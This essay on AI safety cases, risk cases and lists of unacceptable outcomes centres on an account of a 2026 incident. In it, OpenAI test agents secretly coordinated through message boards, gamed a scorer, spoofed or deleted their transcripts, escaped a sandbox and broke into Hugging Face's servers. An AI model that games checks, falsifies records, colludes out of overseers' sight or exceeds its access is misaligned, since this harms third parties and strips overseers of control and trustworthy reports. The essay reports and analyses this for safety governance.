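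The document included a risk of fire in the part of the aircraft where this fire probably began, but badly underestimated it. A developer searching for missing outcomes should therefore also recheck the ones it dismissed.

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages this kind of failure, because they will look for evidence of safety and usually find some. She would prefer engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

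For the invented release, a team asked how the agent might kill 50 people may well start by looking at the customers who run ambulances. That team has no set stopping point, whereas a team asked to show that the agent won't tamper with safety tests can stop once it has run enough tests without finding any tampering.

### A separate team that argues the other side

Haddon-Cave proposed turning safety cases into "risk cases", so that evaluators would concentrate on what could fail. Clymer and colleagues would keep the safety case and add a risk case from a separate team, which would put the AI system "on trial". For the invented release, this could work as follows:

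1. The developer gives outside experts a full description of the release, but not its list of outcomes.
2. The experts write their own threat models for how the release could lead to a catastrophe.
3. Each side replies to the other in writing, and then they meet. Clymer and colleagues point to the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside experts discuss a product, partly on the public record, and hold a formal vote.
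4. The evaluators read both documents and decide.

The experts should not see the list at first because they would probably start by commenting on it. Withholding it also makes it possible to check how thorough they are. If they never mention an outcome already on the list, such as the theft of model weights, their failure to find anything new is weak evidence that the list is complete.

An imaginative team can also keep adding disasters to a risk case indefinitely. Requiring a full threat model for each one helps, because the developer can then dispute a particular step. Funding is another difficulty. Clymer and colleagues want experts to put at least as much effort into risk cases as into safety cases, and suggest that regulators fund capable red teams.

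No AI company seems to commission a risk case in this full sense. OpenAI's September guidelines for training include dissents and "pre-mortems", according to thezvi. In a pre-mortem, staff imagine that a project has already failed and try to explain why. Pre-mortems take little effort and are often useful, but the staff work for the company that wants the project to go ahead. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports from outside the company, but it starts from Anthropic's own account of the risks.

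### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The model behind the attack was a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 and did not plan to release.

According to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, agents in training runs had started leaving notes for one another two months earlier, in May, using Artifactory, a service OpenAI provided for installing software. By late May, they had also exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* adds that people at OpenAI noticed in May and blocked the access, but agents kept exploiting flaws through June. The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it broke down, and OpenAI rebuilt it in early July. The managers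 who dealt with the breakdown did not know that agents had been using Artifactory as a message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

OpenAI ran agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The test took place in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could see the model's full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. On 8 July, agents got around the rebuilt service by writing messages into folder names. One agent set up a main message board, and more than 50 others found it within hours.

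Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research later investigated and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments made while the board was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others.

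Many of the agents believed their tasks were impossible and tried to get the answers by other means or to make the automated scorer accept false ones. Some swapped the test's targets for altered versions, while others set traps to find out how the scorer worked. The agents also learned to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

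By 10 July, an agent had found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the other agents. An agent later combined the credentials with a series of security flaws to run any code it wanted on several of Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Some agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, but others continued those tasks.

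The harm was mainly the break-in itself and the cleanup. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries, and nothing published suggests damage near $1 billion.

Anthropic had this problem too. It disclosed in July that its models had broken into three companies during testing, according to a headline linked in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

### Which outcomes the incident violated

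The published definitions give surprisingly little help with an event that alarmed so many people.

| Outcome or definition | Did the incident violate it? |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe under SB 53 | No. The harm was far too small. |
| Severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No. This threshold is higher still. |
| "All AI system weights will remain on lab servers" (Clymer and colleagues) | No removal of weights has come to light. |
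| "AI systems will not develop weapons of mass destruction" (Clymer and colleagues) | No. |
| Loss of control under the EU Code | Arguably. Nobody at OpenAI was directing the attack, but the company could probably have shut the agents down had it understood what they were doing. |
| A deceptive model that a developer must report under SB 53 | Probably, if the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents falsified records, and the test was about hacking rather than deception. |

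OpenAI had foreseen much of this. Its Preparedness Framework warns that models able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks." But that warning is a comment on a capability threshold, and the framework treats "undermining safeguards" only as a subject for research, so neither passage specifies an event that must not happen.

The incident also took place during testing, which many safety cases leave out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal models only when they might get around oversight. Clymer and colleagues define deployment more broadly, saying in a footnote that internal deployment could include testing a system in a less secure environment than before. Under that definition, running ExploitGym with reduced safeguards might have needed its own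 safety case.

The list for the invented release doesn't cover this attack much better. Its cyberattack outcome covers only essential services, and Hugging Face isn't one. The tampering outcome might apply, since a forged answer can reverse a test result, although here it would make the model look more dangerous than it was. The closest match is the outcome about copies that divide up work over an unmonitored channel, which the developer added almost as an afterthought. But it mentions only copies of the agent, and more than one OpenAI model took part in the hacking. Most of the outcomes also apply only from the start of the six-month window, so the same attack a week before launch wouldn't violate those.

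### An alignment failure or a lapse in security

AI safety researchers have mostly treated the incident as a failure of alignment. The agents pursued an aim that no person had given them, adopted one another's goals, and falsified their records. If models learn to hide their reasoning, the next such group may be harder to catch. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with those of six months earlier. This is her personal impression, but she had studied the evidence closely.

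On this view, a list should include things agents do before any damage occurs, such as falsifying a transcript or secretly recruiting other agents. thezvi would also count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model calls it off for strategic reasons. That would give the developer much more data. But someone would have to decide what counts as an attempt, which is hard when the agent's normal job includes looking for security flaws.

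Cybersecurity specialists have mostly faulted OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. OpenAI had known since May that agents were misusing Artifactory. It later replayed the recorded activity through its improved monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. The replay somewhat overstates how well the monitoring would have worked during the attack, because the engineers already knew what the attack looked like and the recorded agents could not adapt, but 30 hours would have been ample time to shut the agents down.

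The security view adds events to the list that can happen before an agent does anything wrong. For example, a supposedly sealed environment may have a working route to the internet, or a known flaw may go unfixed for more than a week.

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor take a position between the two. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack, but don't think existing security practice will be enough for more capable agents. They expect extra money to do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

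The evidence supports something close to this middle view. If one careless mistake had been the only cause, rebuilding Artifactory should have ended the incident, but the agents found another way to communicate within days. But their behaviour also arose in unusual conditions, with reduced safeguards and, according to a security specialist at Huntress, roughly 200 impossible tasks. Better alignment alone would probably not have been enough either. If 99% of the 1,200 agents had refused to take part, 12 would have remained, and it took only one to find and share the credentials.

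The developer of the invented release can write its list without settling this dispute, because "An agent enters an outside computer without the owner's permission" is a bad outcome under either explanation. The explanations belong in the threat models, which should include both an agent that looks for a way out and an engineer who leaves one open.

### What OpenAI changed

In its September guidelines, OpenAI said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Several measures described by The Indian Express closely match what went wrong in the July incident. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, test their sandboxes and every service a model can access by attacking them, and store transcripts where nobody can alter them. A monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically and alert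 a person on call.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that connects safety cases to the running of its research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job involving agents must be linked to an approved safety case. Control Room can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and if Control Room fails, no research job gets any output. Withdrawing approval of a safety case could therefore have a real practical effect, provided that OpenAI then stops the jobs linked to it.

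OpenAI's account of 18 November then divided its safeguards into three stages. It names events at each stage, though with different degrees of precision.

| Stage | What OpenAI wants to prevent or catch |
|---|---|
| Research and training | A model reaches the live internet |
| Use inside the company | A model gets around security restrictions, takes data out, or sends sensitive information to an unauthorised destination |
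| Release to the public | Misuse, and misaligned behaviour on a large scale |

The first row is close to a well-defined unacceptable outcome. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The events in the second row, which IT之家 describes, are also specific enough to test. The two categories in the third row, which come from OpenAI's own headings, are broad and would still need breaking down.

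An outcome named in general terms can cover later incidents with different causes. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet again, this time through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The outcome "a model in training reaches the internet" covers both this incident and the earlier one, while "agents misuse Artifactory" would have covered only the earlier one.

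David Robinson, who recently left his job as a safety transparency lead at OpenAI, thinks the company's whole approach is too reactive. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports his view that fixing problems only as they emerge practically guarantees failures. He would prefer the redundancy of nuclear power and aviation, where no single fault should cause a disaster. The new measures follow the July attack very closely, which supports his point, though ignoring the attack would be worse. Robinson also cites a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. A developer that promises to stop every copy within a set time should therefore test regularly that it can.

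### Learning from near misses

The notes agents left for one another in May harmed nobody, but they were the best warning OpenAI received. The company has since admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

A near-miss report helps improve the list only if somebody compares the two. The developer could have someone outside the project work out what each near miss might have led to if one more safeguard had failed. Any serious event they identify that isn't on the list is a gap. Doing this for the notes in May would have shown, two months before it happened, that a group of agents might work together without anyone's knowledge.

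SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents, but notes between agents would probably not have met its reporting conditions. According to thezvi's outline, OpenAI's guidelines provide for investigating the root causes of misalignment incidents and then disclosing them publicly.

Staff also have to feel free to report what they see. OpenAI recently fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. The letter gives one side of a dispute about their conduct, but even a justified dismissal can discourage reports if colleagues don't understand which rule the employees broke.

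### Reviewers from outside

METR's investigation shows both what outsiders can contribute and how much they depend on the company and its tools. The three investigators could not read all 70,000 messages in the time they had, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. A developer could reduce this problem by giving investigators a model from another company and having people read a random sample of the messages.

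OpenAI has since invited four organisations to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people there for four months to examine four claims:

- Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
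- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it.

These are useful to check, but they are all claims a safety case would make, so Leveson's objection applies to them. Transluce's assignment is closer to a search for omissions. It will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to see what they lack, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

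The reviewers can publish their conclusions, but OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information. It may not ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

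A company that uses outside reviewers still needs its own staff whose job is to look for new dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, gave this job to a Preparedness team, which was to do research and forecast risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Someone judging a safety case should ask who does this work now and whether that person can delay a release.

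### When to reopen the list

Clymer and colleagues want auditors to monitor whether a safety case still holds and to revoke approval as soon as evidence undermines the case. Their examples include new ways for users to defeat safeguards and AI systems that learn something dangerous while in use.

OpenAI has already reopened its own list. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* explains that models are approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dates largely from 2023. A company that decides case by case when to do this can always find a reason to wait until after the next release. The developer of the invented release should therefore state its conditions before launch and give an outside auditor the power to declare that one has occurred. It could reopen the list within three days if:

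- any incident or near miss, at its own company or another, fits no outcome on the list;
- an agent causes a listed outcome by a route that no threat model describes;
- the developer gives the agent a new tool, a new kind of customer or access to a new network;
- a test that the agent used to fail becomes one that it usually passes.

The first condition will apply quite often, given how many incidents companies disclosed in 2026. Most reviews could be short. The developer should suspend the agent during a review only if the new outcome could lead to a catastrophe before the review ends.

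### How much risk to leave for the unknown

Earlier, the developer set aside 0.01 percentage points of its 0.1% risk limit for outcomes not on its list. There seems to be no standard figure for this, and testing can't determine one, but two rough methods can show whether 0.01 is reasonable.

Two teams searching separately for unacceptable outcomes can use the overlap between their lists to estimate the total number, including those both teams missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, then catching more and counting how many have marks. If the teams find *a* and *b* outcomes, and *m* of these appear on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. Suppose one team finds 12, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same. The estimate is then 15 outcomes, of which the teams have found 14 between them. If only 4 were the same,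 the estimate would be 30, and the teams would have found 18.

This estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every outcome is equally easy to find. Real teams read the same papers and worry about the same dangers, so their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will usually be too low. It also counts all outcomes equally, however likely or severe they are. A large overlap is therefore only mildly reassuring, though a small one is still a clear warning that the teams have missed outcomes.

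The other method is to check the list against past incidents. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California refers to 80 incidents that it says showed a loss of control. Suppose the developer compared its list with all 80 and found that 20 matched no listed outcome. If catastrophes followed the same pattern, a quarter of the total risk would come from unlisted outcomes. If the listed outcomes used their full allowance of 0.09 percentage points, the unlisted ones would add 0.03, bringing the total to 0.12%, which is over the limit. Catastrophes may not follow the pattern of minor incidents, but 20 unmatched incidents would still make a reserve of 0.01 percentage points for unlisted outcomes look hard to defend.

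The developer could raise the reserve to 0.03 and reduce the other shares. As before, the figures are invented.

| Outcome | Old share | New share | New highest acceptable chance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight exfiltration | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.3% |
| Weapons | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.05% |
| Cyberattack | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.15% |
| Loss of control | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.75% |
| Unlisted risk | 0.01 | 0.03 | Does not apply |
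| **Total** | **0.10** | **0.10** | |

A larger reserve for unlisted dangers requires the developer to produce stronger evidence about every listed one, and doesn't by itself reduce the unlisted risk. If the developer simply declares that the unlisted risk equals the reserve, the number is meaningless. The team that wrote the risk case should estimate the unlisted risk, and if the estimate is above 0.03, the developer has to search further, restrict the release or accept that the case has failed.

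thezvi has a more basic doubt. OpenAI's guidelines include an item called "residual risk completeness", and thezvi responds that he continues to worry about "the enumeration pattern", presumably the habit of treating safety as a list of separate dangers. For a system more capable than the people who write the list, this worry is hard to answer, because it may find routes that none of them would think of. General limits on what the agent can reach help here, since they can block a route that nobody has imagined.

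### The revised list for the invented release

The Hugging Face incident suggests four changes. The first is a new outcome, which covers break-ins too small for the cyberattack outcome:

"From the start of testing until the six months end, no AI system the developer trains or runs will enter an outside computer without the owner's permission, unless a person told it to enter that computer. In that period, no such system will reach the internet from an environment the developer has sealed off."

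Break-ins that a customer orders are an exception and stay under the cyberattack outcome. Otherwise, one customer's petty hacking could make the claim false every week. The exception would not have covered the July attack, because OpenAI told its agents to attack the test's targets and never mentioned Hugging Face.

The developer should also make coordination an outcome in its own right and apply it to all its AI systems:

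"From the start of testing until the end of the six months, no group of AI systems will use a channel the developer does not monitor to divide up work that no person assigned to them."

Third, the tampering outcome should now cover an agent that falsifies or deletes its own transcript, or interferes with the scoring of any test, whether that improves or worsens the result. Finally, the outcomes on cyberattack, tampering and shutdown should apply from the start of testing instead of from launch. The weight exfiltration outcome already does, and the outcome about safety-critical equipment can stay as it is because it concerns customers.

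The new outcome on break-ins will be difficult to defend. Suppose the developer gives it 0.005 percentage points from the share for loss of control. OpenAI's models got onto the internet without permission in May, July and September. If the invented developer's record were similar, such an event would be almost certain within six months, and the developer would have to show that no more than one in 20,000 such events leads to a catastrophe, which it has no way to do. If it could defend a figure of one in 1,000, the chance of such an event would have to be below 5%. The developer would probably have to remove every network route out of its test environments and have an outside team attack them for some months before it could claim that.

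The July attack fits three outcomes on the revised list, but this is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the developer revised it with that attack in mind. The next incident at any AI company would be a fairer test. Before the details come out, the developer can give its list to someone who had no part in writing it. Once the details are public, that person can record whether the incident fits any outcome on the list.
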